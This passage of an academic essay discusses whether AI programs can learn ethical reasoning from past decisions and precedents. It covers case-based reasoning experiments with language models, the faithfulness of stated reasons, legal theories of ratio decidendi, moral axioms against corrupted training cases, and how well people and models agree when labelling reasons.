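| 6 | 54%, 60% | 64%, 54% | 24%, 46% |
| 8 | 46%, 62% | 52%, 48% | 74%, 66% |
| 10 | 18%, 80% | 28%, 44% | 98%, 96% |

A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, showed much the same pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that language models can handle a few factors by themselves but need formal rules to support them when there are many. With the single prompts, the models sometimes counted the factors for and against, even when told to ignore which side a factor favoured.

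The high scores in the last row should be read with care, because a new case with all ten factors covers every possible precedent, so the right answer in step 2 is always yes. With six factors, only about one precedent in sixteen is relevant, and the models tended to accept irrelevant ones. All ten precedents are then irrelevant a little over half the time, which makes the default the correct answer. A program that ignored the precedents would have beaten AAM-CBR here. Even for relevant precedents, the models extracted the right factors only about 80 per cent of the time. They worked from short descriptions that a language model had written to fit those factors, and a real ethics opinion would be much harder to read.

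"Correct" in this experiment also means only that the answer matches what AA-CBR would produce from perfectly coded cases. The researchers assigned the precedents' outcomes themselves, with few constraints, so the results don't show whether a decision was sensible. More recent language models may do better with a single prompt, and the experiment does not rule out a program that reads precedents well without any factors. It does suggest that deciding whether an old case is relevant is hard even when the list of possible factors is short and known.

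### Right verdicts for bad reasons

The main objection to learning from verdicts is that a program can give the right verdict for a bad reason. If every killing by Jack in the training stories is impermissible and every killing by Jill is permissible, a network can judge them all correctly just by learning the names. It would then fail on stories in which the names were swapped.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that researchers have tested language models too much on verdicts. Their paper, for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of these models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a standard of correctness, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

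They would prefer to ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts that sensible people could accept, and it can give adequate reasons for them. It treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Sensible people disagree on many hard questions, so a high score against one group's answers may show only that the model shares that group's opinions. Reasons also help others predict what an agent will do. If Victor's adviser recommends telling the client because the client has a right to know, Victor can guess what it would say about a client who already knows, which the recommendation alone would not help him do.

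A defender of verdicts without reasons could reply that people often cannot justify their moral intuitions either, and that we still trust an experienced nurse whose judgements have usually proved right. This is a fair point when new cases resemble old ones, but it is weaker for a program that anyone can ask about anything, as Delphi's visitors did, because a good record on familiar questions gives little protection against mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

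Snoswell and colleagues also question whether the prose in these tests is as free of coding as it looks. Almost every test scenario they found had already reduced the case to a few sentences of morally relevant facts, which they compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. The story about Victor, for example, mentions his inexperience but omits irrelevant details such as what he had for lunch. A program given a week of his emails would first have to notice his inexperience. Only one of the 69 papers came close to testing this ability.

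### What a stated reason shows

Language models can now give reasons for their moral recommendations, which Guarini's network could not do. A user who describes Victor's dilemma will get a recommendation and several paragraphs of reasons, without anyone having to code a vocabulary of reasons by hand. Some of the studies in the survey found that people rated models' moral reasoning as highly as human reasoning, or higher. On this view, the objection that learned systems don't state their reasons is out of date.

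The reply is partly persuasive. A stated reason gives the user something to check against the facts and argue with. If the model cites a duty that lawyers do not have, Victor can find the error by looking it up. Asking for an explanation can also improve the answer. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues found that, with single prompts, the model predicted outcomes more accurately after generating an explanation.

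But a good explanation does not show that the model reached its verdict for the reason it gives. It might have chosen "tell" because most stories about secrets end that way, and then produced a respectable argument for it. None of the 69 papers investigated whether the models' verdicts were actually based on the justifications they gave. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to connect the study of moral reasoning with existing work on "faithfulness", meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

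Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affected its verdict by changing the facts of the case. Suppose the model says Victor must tell the client because he has never handled such a transaction. A researcher could change the story so that he has handled fifty, and separately change only the client's name. If the verdict stays the same after the first change, the inexperience may not have mattered, although the model might have had another sufficient reason. If the verdict changes with the name, something is clearly wrong. Several such variations would give better evidence of the model's reasons than a single well-written explanation.

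To run this check on hundreds of dilemmas, someone would have to identify the fact behind each stated reason and decide when two differently worded sentences give the same reason. This is much of what an encoder does, though the researcher would be coding the model's answers and could leave the original cases in prose.

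## Whether past decisions reveal the reasons behind them

A board that ruled on a lawyer's case in 1985 considered only one set of facts. A program that learns from the ruling has to infer the reason from whatever the board wrote down, which may be only the verdict. With a language model, a researcher can change one fact in Victor's dilemma, ask again, and see whether the answer changes.

### How many reasons fit one verdict

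An ethics board required a lawyer in roughly Victor's position to tell his client about his own inexperience. Suppose it had given no explanation. The client's right to know (p1) and future goodwill (p2) favoured telling, and the lawyer's financial loss (c1) favoured silence. In the reason model, the board could have had any of three reasons. Each fully explains the ruling, but they have different consequences for later lawyers.

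| The board's reason | Later case with only p1 and c1 | Later case with only p2 and c1 |
|---|---|---|
| The right to know | Must tell | Either verdict |
| Goodwill | Either verdict | Must tell |
| Both together | Either verdict | Either verdict |

A later board may reach either verdict wherever the first board's reason did not rank the remaining factor above a financial loss.

A decision with *n* factors on the winning side could have been made for any of 2ⁿ − 1 reasons, one for each non-empty set of those factors. Three factors give 7 possible reasons. If all 18 principles in ProEthica's draft of Case 24-2 had favoured the winning side, there would have been 262,143. The possibilities multiply across decisions, so ten decisions with three winning factors each allow 7¹⁰ combinations of reasons, or about 282 million, including any that are inconsistent.

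All three reasons imply that a lawyer must tell if his case contains both p1 and p2, and nothing against telling except c1. Under the result model, this is all that the ruling establishes.

The real reason for a decision may also be missing from the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joseph Raz's example of Ann, who faces an important investment decision after a long, stressful day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason. If she turns the investment down, a program that had recorded only its advantages and drawbacks would infer that the drawbacks were greater, although Ann did not trust herself to judge that. The program would make the same mistake about a complaint that an ethics board dismissed because it arrived too late.

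### How further decisions narrow the possibilities

Suppose the board hears a second lawyer's case, where the only factors are the right to know and the financial loss, and allows him to stay silent. The financial loss is the only possible reason for that ruling, so the board has ranked it (c1) above the right to know (p1). If the board is consistent, it can't have required the first lawyer to tell because of the right to know alone. If it also allows silence in a third case, where the only factors are goodwill and the financial loss, goodwill alone can't explain the first ruling either. That ruling must have depended on the right to know and goodwill together.

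Suppose the board had instead required the second lawyer to tell. The program would learn that p1 outranks c1, because only p1 could have supported this decision. But all three explanations of the first ruling would still be possible. A program can therefore learn enough to predict a later lawyer's duty without identifying the reason for the first ruling.

Boards do not choose their cases to help a program, so the useful combinations of factors may never come up. With 26 factors, there are about 67 million possible case descriptions. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) proposes dividing each case into the issues the court must settle, such as whether a company took measures to protect its secret from outsiders. In the paper's tree of issues, no issue depends directly on more than five factors or other issues, so at most 32 combinations would settle each one. Fewer than 150 precedents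 would settle the whole tree, even under the result model. That number is realistic, since the prediction program IBP used over 180 cases. But the precedents would have to contain the right combinations, the program would need data on how the court decided each issue as well as who won, and people would have to supply the tree.

Even a ranking that the cases settle may explain little. Ross gives the example of a promise that one should break to prevent an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that calling the duty to prevent the accident "stronger" merely restates the conclusion that it prevails. Similarly, "p1 outranks c1" could accurately summarize the board's decisions without telling a lawyer why his client's right to know mattered so much.

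### What lawyers look for in a decision

Lawyers distinguish the binding ground of a decision, its *ratio decidendi*, from remarks the judge made in passing. They have argued for more than a century about how to find the *ratio*.

In the 1890s the American legal scholar Eugene Wambaugh proposed an inversion test for finding the ground of a decision. One reverses a proposition that might be the ground and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had accepted the reversed version. If so, the original proposition was not the ground. In the first lawyer's case, one would suppose that the right to know does *not* outweigh the financial loss. The board could still have required him to tell if goodwill was enough by itself, but nobody knows whether it was. The test also fails if each factor was sufficient separately, because it rejects both and leaves the decision with no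 ground.

Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that the ground of a decision consists of the material facts of the case and its outcome, since many judgments give little or no reasoning. Lücke, in *Ratio Decidendi*, considers this the best explanation yet proposed, but finds both "material" and "facts" ambiguous. Lücke would read "facts" as the actual facts of the precedent, which lawyers compare with new cases by analogy, rather than as classes of facts to which they apply a rule. An encoder who turns "has never handled this kind of transaction" into the factor "inexperienced" has already chosen a class. Someone also has to decide whether a fact such as the goodwill was material, and usually looks for the answer in the court's opinion.

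Later courts sometimes reinterpret a reason even when the first court stated it clearly. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, imagines a court that finds an airline guilty of discrimination for refusing to carry a passenger's dog. The court's reason is that the dog was an assistance animal, but the dog was also on a leash or in a cage. A later court that wants to rule against a passenger with an unrestrained assistance dog can say that the first decision depended on both facts. If courts could do this without limit, they could expand every reason to include all the factors that favored the winning side, and the reason model would turn into the result model.

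Mullins suggests that related decisions make such rereadings harder. Suppose another court also relied on a dog being an assistance animal, in a case where the passenger had bought it a separate ticket but the leash factor was absent. Considered separately, each decision fits three possible reasons, which makes nine combinations. If both courts had the same reason, it must be that the dog was an assistance animal, since the cases share no other winning factor. Narrowing nine combinations to one depends on knowing that the courts had the same reason, and in Mullins's example they said so. Mullins is inclined to treat this as a matter of coherence more than a strict rule. A court could still reread one decision by itself, but doing so would look opportunistic.

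Builders also have to choose which reason the program should find. *The Ratio Decidendi of a Case* distinguishes two uses of "ratio decidendi", one for the rule the judge explicitly states and another for the rule that binds later courts. Grant Lamond, whose work Horty built on, thinks courts rarely state the ratio explicitly and later courts usually construct it. A program trained to find what the board wrote could therefore be wrong about what later boards will treat as binding.

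Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *What About the Precedent*, tested whether a precedent's facts or its arguments help more in predicting later decisions. They contrasted Goodhart's view with that of Lord Halsbury, who held that the judge's arguments are the binding part of a decision. Their data were judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which present the facts and the arguments under separate headings. They used a neural network to predict which articles of the human rights convention the court would find violated. Every version of the network received the facts of the new case. One also received the outcomes and facts of the precedents the court had cited, and another received their outcomes and arguments.

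The precedents' facts reduced the network's uncertainty about the outcome by 6 per cent, and their arguments reduced it by 10 per cent. Judges' explanations therefore seem to contain useful information that the facts do not. However, neither reduction is large. For several articles, including the one on the right to life, the facts helped more, though there were few cases for each article. The network also read only the beginning of long texts. Part of the arguments' advantage may come from their naming the convention's articles, which the facts never mention. The network didn't have to give a reason when it predicted an outcome, so although the experiment shows that opinions are informative, it doesn't show that a program can recover the reason for a decision.

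### Features that change sides

Counting the possible reasons is this simple only if the right to know favours telling wherever it occurs. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects that assumption. According to his *holism* about reasons, a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her. But if you discover that she stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you no longer have that reason.

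Four invented rulings about telling a client the truth show what holism would do to a program that learns from cases.

| Situation | Calm client | Client whom the truth would alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The transaction is over, and the lawyer would lose a small fee | Tell | Stay silent |
| The client can still hire a specialist, and the lawyer would lose his practice | Stay silent | Tell |

After the transaction, alarm would only make the client miserable. Before it, an alarmed client would hire a specialist, while a calm one would do nothing and the lawyer would lose his practice to no purpose. These rulings are debatable but not absurd.

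A program that must always count alarm in the same direction cannot learn all four rulings. The reason model and MedEthEx both have this limitation. MedEthEx's rule sets only minimum scores, so a better score on a duty can never count against an action. But a program that lets the effect of alarm depend on the other facts can fit the rulings easily. Holism therefore rules out learning from cases only when the program fixes the direction in which each reason counts.

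A program that assumes less about how features combine also learns less from each decision. With no such assumptions, each of the 67 million combinations of 26 features could have its own verdict, and the program could learn nothing about the rest from a ruling on one. It might assume, for example, that features affect each other only in pairs, which leaves 325 pairs to learn about. The decisions may provide some evidence for such an assumption, but the program has to make one before it can generalise from them at all.

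A generalist, who thinks that moral reasons depend on general principles, can reply that "alarm" is a badly described factor. Distress that serves no purpose counts against telling, and a warning that the client can use counts in favour. If an encoder replaces alarm with these two factors, each keeps the same direction in all four rulings. This is a good reply, but it moves the difficulty from learning the rule to describing the cases, because someone has to notice the difference between the two situations before writing the new factors.

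Dancy is also a particularist, meaning he denies that moral reasons need any basis in general principles. A particularist would expect the new factors to have exceptions too, such as a client whose alarm leads him to hire a fraud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if particularism is true, principles may still be useful in moral reasoning. That depends on whether the particular facts fall into patterns that people can summarise. For a program, one could test this by tracking how often encoders have to split factors. If they still do so as often after two hundred cases as after twenty, fixed directions are probably hopeless in that field. If the splitting nearly stops, fixed directions may be good enough.

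### Keeping verdicts consistent without fixed principles

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how people resolve conflicts between their moral judgements by comparing cases, which they call *moral consistency reasoning*. Paulo (2019) retells their example in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother reluctantly concluded that the family had to surrender him, because the Nazis would murder them if they found him there. Her son Marius then asked what she would want another family to do if he were in the same position in Oslo. The idea of surrendering Marius repelled her, and she could see no morally relevant difference between the two young men, so she changed her mind about Jan.

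Campbell and Kumar call her two responses *practically* inconsistent, because they would have led to incompatible actions if the cases had been the same. The responses did not contradict each other logically, since they concerned different people. On their account, someone who notices such a conflict looks for a difference between the cases that would justify the different responses. If the difference they find does not seem morally relevant, they feel the inconsistency and either revise the less tenable judgement or look for another difference.

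Peter Singer's argument about famine relief works this way. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a pond but need not give money to save a starving child abroad. If distance does not seem to justify the difference, someone may suggest that it is justified because many other people could help the starving child. Singer then imagines idle bystanders at the pond and asks whether the duty to save the drowning child disappears.

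This kind of reasoning is compatible with holism because it requires only a judgment about whether a difference matters between these two cases. It also suggests that asking a board about a well-chosen variation is a better way to find its reason than studying its old verdicts. The board's answer to "Would he still have to tell if there were no goodwill to gain?" would show whether it ranks the right to know above the financial loss. For a ruling from 1985, however, the board's members may no longer be available to answer.

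The example also shows a risk in learning from stored verdicts. A program that had recorded the mother's first judgement would have learned that her family's safety outweighed a stranger's life, a view she soon rejected. She could also have made her judgements consistent by revising the other one. As Campbell notes, she could have answered that a family in Oslo would have to surrender Marius too.

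### What a board decided and what was right

A program might recover every reason a board had and still learn bad morality, because the board may have been wrong. *Taking Principles Seriously* argues that nobody can validly derive what people ought to do from facts about what they do or believe. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to converse from Twitter users, soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks. Anyone who adds the premise that machines ought to share our values has to justify it.

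According to the same paper, replacing the public with experts does not solve the problem, because research has found that professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant influences as other people's. A program that derived its principles from those judgements could not use the principles to check the judgements without arguing in a circle. The paper therefore proposes taking moral principles from ethical theory and using learning only for factual questions. For example, a program could learn from data how often inexperienced lawyers cost their clients money, but not whether clients have a right to know.

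A defender of precedent can reply that a board's decision is very different from an opinion poll, which counts even careless answers. The board examines the facts, applies a code that its profession has adopted, and publishes reasons that others can criticise. Its decision is also a claim about what the lawyer ought to do, so the program doesn't have to derive an "ought" from habit alone. The program still needs the premise that the board is usually right or has the authority to decide.

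This reply is fairly convincing for professional duties, but weaker on whether those duties are right. A board of engineers may share the interests and blind spots of other engineers, and its published reasons may conceal them. Still, published reasons give outsiders a chance to catch a mistake. If a board wrote that a lawyer could stay silent because clients seldom understand such things anyway, a reader could see that the reasoning was bad and reject the decision, which they couldn't do from the verdict alone.

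A bad decision can also make a program draw wrong conclusions from good ones. Suppose the board let the second lawyer stay silent only because he was a friend of its chairman. A program that trusted this ruling would conclude that the first lawyer's duty could not have rested on the right to know alone, even though that may have been the board's actual reason.

### Moral axioms against bad training cases

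Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested one protection against bad training cases. They took 133 descriptions of misconduct from psychological studies of moral development. Some described moral wrongs, such as hitting people, and others described breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. Olson and Forbus then reversed the evaluations so that the training data presented every action as obligatory.

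The experiment compared two versions of a program that learns norms, one with only the training data and one that also had five moral axioms. The axioms prohibited harm, unfairness, restricting someone's freedom and restricting access to resources, and required helping others. A database of general knowledge connected them to particular actions, so the program could infer, for example, that kicking a dog harms an agent and is therefore wrong, regardless of the training data. The test used the 109 descriptions that remained after duplicates were removed.

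| Type of norm | Desired response | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | Reject the reversed training | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | Reject the reversed training | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | Accept the reversed training | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms kept the program from learning that it should hit people, and hardly interfered with learning table manners. The only convention it rejected was talking back to a teacher, which it had connected with harm. The axioms failed on obligations because a duty to help does not imply a duty to help in every particular way, whereas a ban on harm implies a ban on every way of harming someone. The program therefore could not infer from the duty to help that one should share, and could not reject being taught that one should not help an injured person.

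These are good results for prohibitions, but Olson and Forbus made the test somewhat easier. They changed the label to match the axioms where the earlier studies disagreed about whether an action broke a moral rule or a convention, and they added concepts by hand when the database lacked one that an axiom needed. The axioms came from people, so the experiment supports the view that a program needs some moral principles from outside its training cases.

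The axioms help less with the mistakes an ethics board is likely to make. A board will hardly ever rule that hitting people is obligatory, but it may well give a client's interests too little weight. If Victor speaks, he loses his fee, and if he stays silent, his client may lose money. A ban on harm could condemn both actions, and the axioms do not rank one harm above the other. Olson and Forbus regard such contradictions as useful because they identify moral dilemmas, and suggest that comparing degrees of harm might resolve some of them. A case base of past decisions was supposed to supply that comparison.

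### A test with the reasons hidden

Researchers could measure how much past decisions reveal about the reasons behind them by collecting decisions in which a board stated its reasons. Two people would independently mark the factors each board said it relied on. A program would receive only the facts and verdicts of, say, two hundred cases, and would have to name the reason for each decision. The researchers would then compare its answers with the boards' stated reasons.

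The program's scores should be compared with simple baselines. A random guess would be right one time in seven for a decision with three winning factors, but a program that always named the board's most common reason might do much better without learning anything about the individual cases. The program should also predict the board's verdicts in new cases, since two different reasons may imply the same duties. A second version could read the full opinions, and the difference in scores would show how much the written explanations add.

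Whoever wrote up the facts probably knew the board's reason and left out details that seemed irrelevant, so the parties' original submissions would be a fairer source where they survive. If a board gave two reasons and called each sufficient, either should count as correct. The test would measure only whether a program can recover boards' official reasons, which may differ from the ones that persuaded their members.

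The experiments on court opinions come close to this design but do not carry it out. Valvoda and colleagues scored predicted outcomes, and Gray and colleagues gave their model the courts' analysis before it proposed any factors. The human rights judgments would suit the test well because they already separate the facts from the arguments, and so would the engineering board's opinions, which begin with a narrative. If a program could find the hidden reasons from facts and verdicts alone, encoders could concentrate on recording the facts. If it needed the opinions, even a very large number of unexplained decisions would be poor training material, and these include most of the moral decisions people make in private.

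## How reliably people and programs assign reasons, alternatives and criticality

To test whether a program can recover hidden reasons, two people first have to mark which reasons each board relied on. If they often disagree, nobody can tell whether the program's score is good or bad. The same problem arises with the reasons, alternative actions and criticality labels in Truth-Teller's descriptions, because a second person or a program might have entered different ones.

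### How to measure agreement about reasons

Suppose two encoders read 100 dilemmas like Victor's and mark whether the client's right to know is a reason in each. They give the same answer in 80 of them. But if each encoder marks the reason as present in 80 cases, two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

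$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These encoders have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had marked the reason as present in only half of the cases, the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.60.

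*MoReBench* measured agreement between experts on a related task. Experts first wrote criteria for a good analysis of each moral scenario, for example that the answer considers everyone affected. Two experts then independently judged whether three language models' answers to 100 scenarios met each criterion. Their kappa was 0.75, which means they agreed about 87.5 per cent of the time if each marked half of the criteria as met.

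The builders also tested how well language models could do this grading, comparing the models' grades with one expert's judgement on each of 7,176 pairs of answer and criterion. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a label combines how often a model is right when it uses the label with how many of the correct instances it finds. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.775. The most expensive model in the main comparison cost $259 to run and did slightly worse than one that cost 86 cents.

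Converting between kappa and macro-F1 puts the experts and the programs on the same scale. When two graders use "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2, so the experts would score about 0.875 against each other. On the same assumption, GPT-5's score corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55. The real gap is probably smaller, because each program's score is for the group of answers, out of five, that it graded worst. The experts' score is also a rough ceiling, since a program that copied one expert perfectly would still score only about 0.875 against the other.

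Graders had a much easier job here than Truth-Teller's encoder, because they only had to recognise a consideration that someone else had put into words, while she had to think of the reasons herself. Even whether a consideration is present can be contentious in a real dispute. In the American trade-secret case *Arco v. Chemcast* (1980), the plaintiff argued that the defendant's product was identical to its own, and the court rejected this. Once the court had settled which factors were present, they all favoured the defendant, so it had no opposing factors to weigh.

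### Finding reasons without a list

Another *MoReBench* experiment gives some idea of how far experts agree when they have to find the considerations themselves. Two groups of experts wrote answers of around 500 words to 30 scenarios, and these were meant to be high-quality answers. The first group's best answers scored 0.53 on average against the criteria for those scenarios, where 1 is perfect, and the second group's best scored 0.55. The word limit may explain much of the shortfall, since a scenario has 23 criteria on average and some concern how clearly the answer is argued. Still, one careful expert's analysis seems a poor guide to everything other experts would list.

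Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave language models the experts' task of writing the list of criteria. A model then judged how much of the experts' list each new list captured, on 100 scenarios.

| Model | Captured by the model's own list of criteria | Captured by its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
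| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Asking for a list brings out more considerations than asking for an answer, which is useful for encoding because an encoder needs the list. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either listing moral considerations is now easy for almost any model, or the judge gave credit for vague entries. An entry such as "considers the interests of everyone affected" might count as covering half a dozen specific criteria. Scoring each list against the criteria for a different scenario would test this. If the lists still captured 60 per cent, most of their success would come from vague entries.

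Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only one side had included. They did this for 11 models and the 100 scenarios where the experts seemed to have the most unique points, and found 5,748 on the models' side and 2,542 on the experts'. They conclude that models add a great deal. The breakdown by type makes this less impressive for anyone who wants coded reasons:

| Type of consideration | Only in the experts' lists | Only in the models' lists |
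|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations and limits of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of one's perspective | 285 | 829 |

The first three rows are the closest to reasons for or against an action, and their totals are nearly equal, at 1,330 for the experts and 1,448 for the models. Most of the models' surplus is advice on how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The advice is sensible, but an encoder could not enter it as one of Victor's reasons.

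Within those rows, the experts more often included effects on institutions and on someone's career, money or reputation, while the models more often included deception, dignity and shame. In Victor's case, a model's draft might cover the dishonesty of silence well but omit what a botched transaction would do to the client's business. A person checking the draft should probably look first for practical losses it left out.

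The wording of a reason also affects whether a checker finds it in an answer. Zhu and Lazar paired 5,181 expert criteria with model criteria that made the same or a similar point, and had a model check both against the same answer. In 887 pairs, or 17 per cent, the answer met one criterion and failed the other. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the figure was 9 per cent. The experts' versions were usually harder to meet because they added conditions, for example that a suggestion be both suitable and humane.

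Zhu and Lazar regard many of these conditions as faults, because *MoReBench*'s own instructions ask for criteria that most good answers would meet. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that were too specific, and a second model checked the rewrites. This changed 44 per cent of the experts' criteria and raised the tested models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3, which is good evidence that the original scores partly measured wording. However, the rewriting also made the standard easier to meet, and language models decided what counted as too specific. The specific version may be better for a case base, because "the client will lose the deposit on Friday" can distinguish two cases that both fit "the client may suffer harm".

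Programs can also add reasons that do not belong to a case. Zhang, Gray and Savelka (2025) discuss a pilot study in which people evaluated legal arguments written by language models. Each argument had three steps: the plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant distinguishes it and cites another, and the plaintiff replies. The arguments had the right structure, but the models sometimes introduced factors absent from the cases. Capture rates cannot detect this mistake because they only count how many expected items appear.

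### Different ideas of what a case contains

Encoders may disagree because one of them was careless or because they have different ideas of what a case is. Saso-Baudaux, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What Clinical Ethical Cases Are*, reviewed the methods that hospital ethicists use to analyse cases. The team, 21 of whose 25 members are clinical ethicists in Canada, found nine families of methods. These vary considerably in how they describe a case and in what else they consider, such as emotions or who has power over whom.

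Ethicists who work from general principles tend to see a case as a dilemma, pragmatists as a morally problematic situation, and narrative ethicists as a story. Some methods limit the case to the ethical conflict, while others cover the whole consultation, including where it happened and who took part. Saso-Baudaux and colleagues think these differences plausibly affect which factors an ethicist considers relevant and when she considers the matter resolved.

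Suppose a daughter asks a doctor not to tell her father that he has cancer. An encoder who looks for conflicting principles might record the father's right to know and the distress the news would cause. A narrative ethicist might add that he hid his wife's diagnosis from her ten years ago and later regretted it. A third encoder might record that the daughter translates for him, so he hears only what she chooses to pass on. The three would list different reasons even though they read the same file and none made a mistake.

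Training encoders with a shared manual would raise their agreement, but partly because the manual would decide in advance which of these things count. A high kappa among people trained on the same manual is evidence that they can apply it consistently, but not that an ethicist from another tradition would accept their reasons.

Written decisions also omit some considerations, because a board explaining how it reached its conclusion has little need to mention those that both parties took for granted or that seemed too weak to matter. If no opinion mentions that clients trust their lawyers, a program may never list trust as a reason, even though every decision depends on it. Hospital notes might similarly leave out the daughter's role as translator because everyone on the ward knew about it.

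### What disagreement does to a learner

Small error rates add up because each case needs several labels. If encoders enter each of six factors correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only 53 per cent of cases will have no errors. A method that gives each factor a weight and averages over hundreds of cases can tolerate some of these errors. The reason model is more sensitive to them, since one missing factor can create a duty that the board never imposed.

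Adding encoders helps if their mistakes are random. If three encoders are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right in about 90 per cent of cases. With five encoders, the figure rises to about 94 per cent. Voting does not help in the same way when encoders disagree about ethics. If two out of three think that Victor's hope of future goodwill is too selfish to count as a reason, the program learns that it doesn't count. A larger panel would only give a more precise estimate of how many people hold that view.

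A program could instead keep the disagreement. In the doctoral thesis *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) develops a way to learn what a group believes is right from what its members say, allowing for ambiguous and unreliable statements. The method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a source can assign part of its support to "I can't tell".

Suppose, for example, that each encoder's label counts as 0.6 support for the answer the encoder chose and 0.4 for "can't tell". If two encoders both mark goodwill as a reason, the ordinary rule for combining sources gives 0.84 for "reason" and 0.16 for "can't tell". If one marks it as a reason and the other marks it as not a reason, the rule multiplies their support, discards the contradictory part (0.36) and divides the rest by 0.64. This gives 0.375 for each view and 0.25 for "can't tell". Olson modifies the combination rule and studies norms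 of behaviour rather than reasons in cases, but the approach would suit disputed reasons well. An adviser built this way could warn Victor that people disagree about goodwill.

### Tailorability and MoralDM

Agreement does not rule out *tailorability*, the risk that the people who build a moral reasoning program shape the encoding to produce the answer they hope to see. They often choose the test cases, encode them and know which answer they want, and they may shape the encoding without intending to cheat. If a program fails to match Victor's case with Terry's, a builder may look again at the description, decide that the client's right to know really belongs under fairness, and move it. The change may be an improvement, but she probably would not have looked again if the program had given the expected result, and a colleague who shares her expectations would approve the change.

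Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and their colleagues addressed this problem in MoralDM, a program they presented in 2008. They took dilemmas from other researchers' psychology experiments and supplied them in simplified English, which a language system translated into the formal statements that MoralDM reasoned with. The program used general rules and comparisons with dilemmas already solved. It represented *sacred* values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary benefits, by orders of magnitude instead of exact numbers. The team reported that MoralDM could reproduce findings about how people decide, and did better as it accumulated examples.

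Simplified English reduces tailorability because a builder can no longer adjust the formal description directly. Some tailorability remains because somebody still has to simplify the story and, in the engineers' flood case, choose between "refused" and "postponed". But anyone can compare the simplified story with the original, whereas few readers could check a page of logic. The match with psychological findings shows that the program decides as people do, not that it decides well.

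Forbus later supervised Olson's thesis, which continues this use of ordinary language. The program reads sentences such as "You should not eat in the library" and extracts the evaluation ("should not"), the behaviour (eating) and the context (the library). Even for this sentence, the language system has to choose among several possible meanings. Olson tested the method on 105 sentences. Sentences of this kind state a norm explicitly, so they are much easier to interpret than an ethics opinion, where a reason may be spread over three paragraphs and never appear with the word "should".

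A similar problem can arise when programs prepare the test material. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had a language model write a credit card application for each combination of factors, then had a model extract the factors again. They kept an application only if the two sets matched, and dropped the combination after ten failed attempts. This is a reasonable way to ensure that the labels are correct, but it also removes the descriptions that are hardest for a model to code, which real applications would include.

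The simplest protection is to have people who don't know how the program works encode the cases. The builders could also promise not to change any entry after the first run except to correct an error, and to publish the results from before and after any correction.

### Options that nobody tried

Alternative actions are harder to recover from a decision than reasons are. A disciplinary board has to decide whether an engineer broke a rule, so it describes what he did and compares it with what the rule required. The parties have little reason to discuss a third course that nobody took. Even a board that suggests one usually doesn't need to be thorough, and can say that the engineer should have reported the danger without listing the other people he could have called.

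Language models can at least suggest practical steps. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, 594 of the considerations found only in the models' lists were about such steps, compared with 132 of those found only in the experts' lists. But these entries describe what a good answer should contain, and Zhu and Lazar did not ask experts whether the steps would have worked.

*MoReBench* comes a little closer, since experts wrote the criteria. About 16 per cent of them concern helpful outcomes, including whether an analysis makes clear which actions are available and what each would lead to. The paper scored the text that models produced while thinking, before their final answer. GPT-5-mini satisfied 71 per cent of these criteria, Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 27 per cent. The Claude models often discussed the considerations at length and then recommended a "nuanced compromise"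 without saying what to do. These models date from 2025, and their final answers may have been more practical, but the scores differ too much to assume that every capable model will supply good alternatives.

The scenarios usually offer two actions. In the test with the experts' answers, the two groups argued for opposite conclusions and received nearly equal scores, which suggests that the criteria do not favour either side. Neither group argued for a third option, so the test does not show whether the criteria would be fair to an argument for one.

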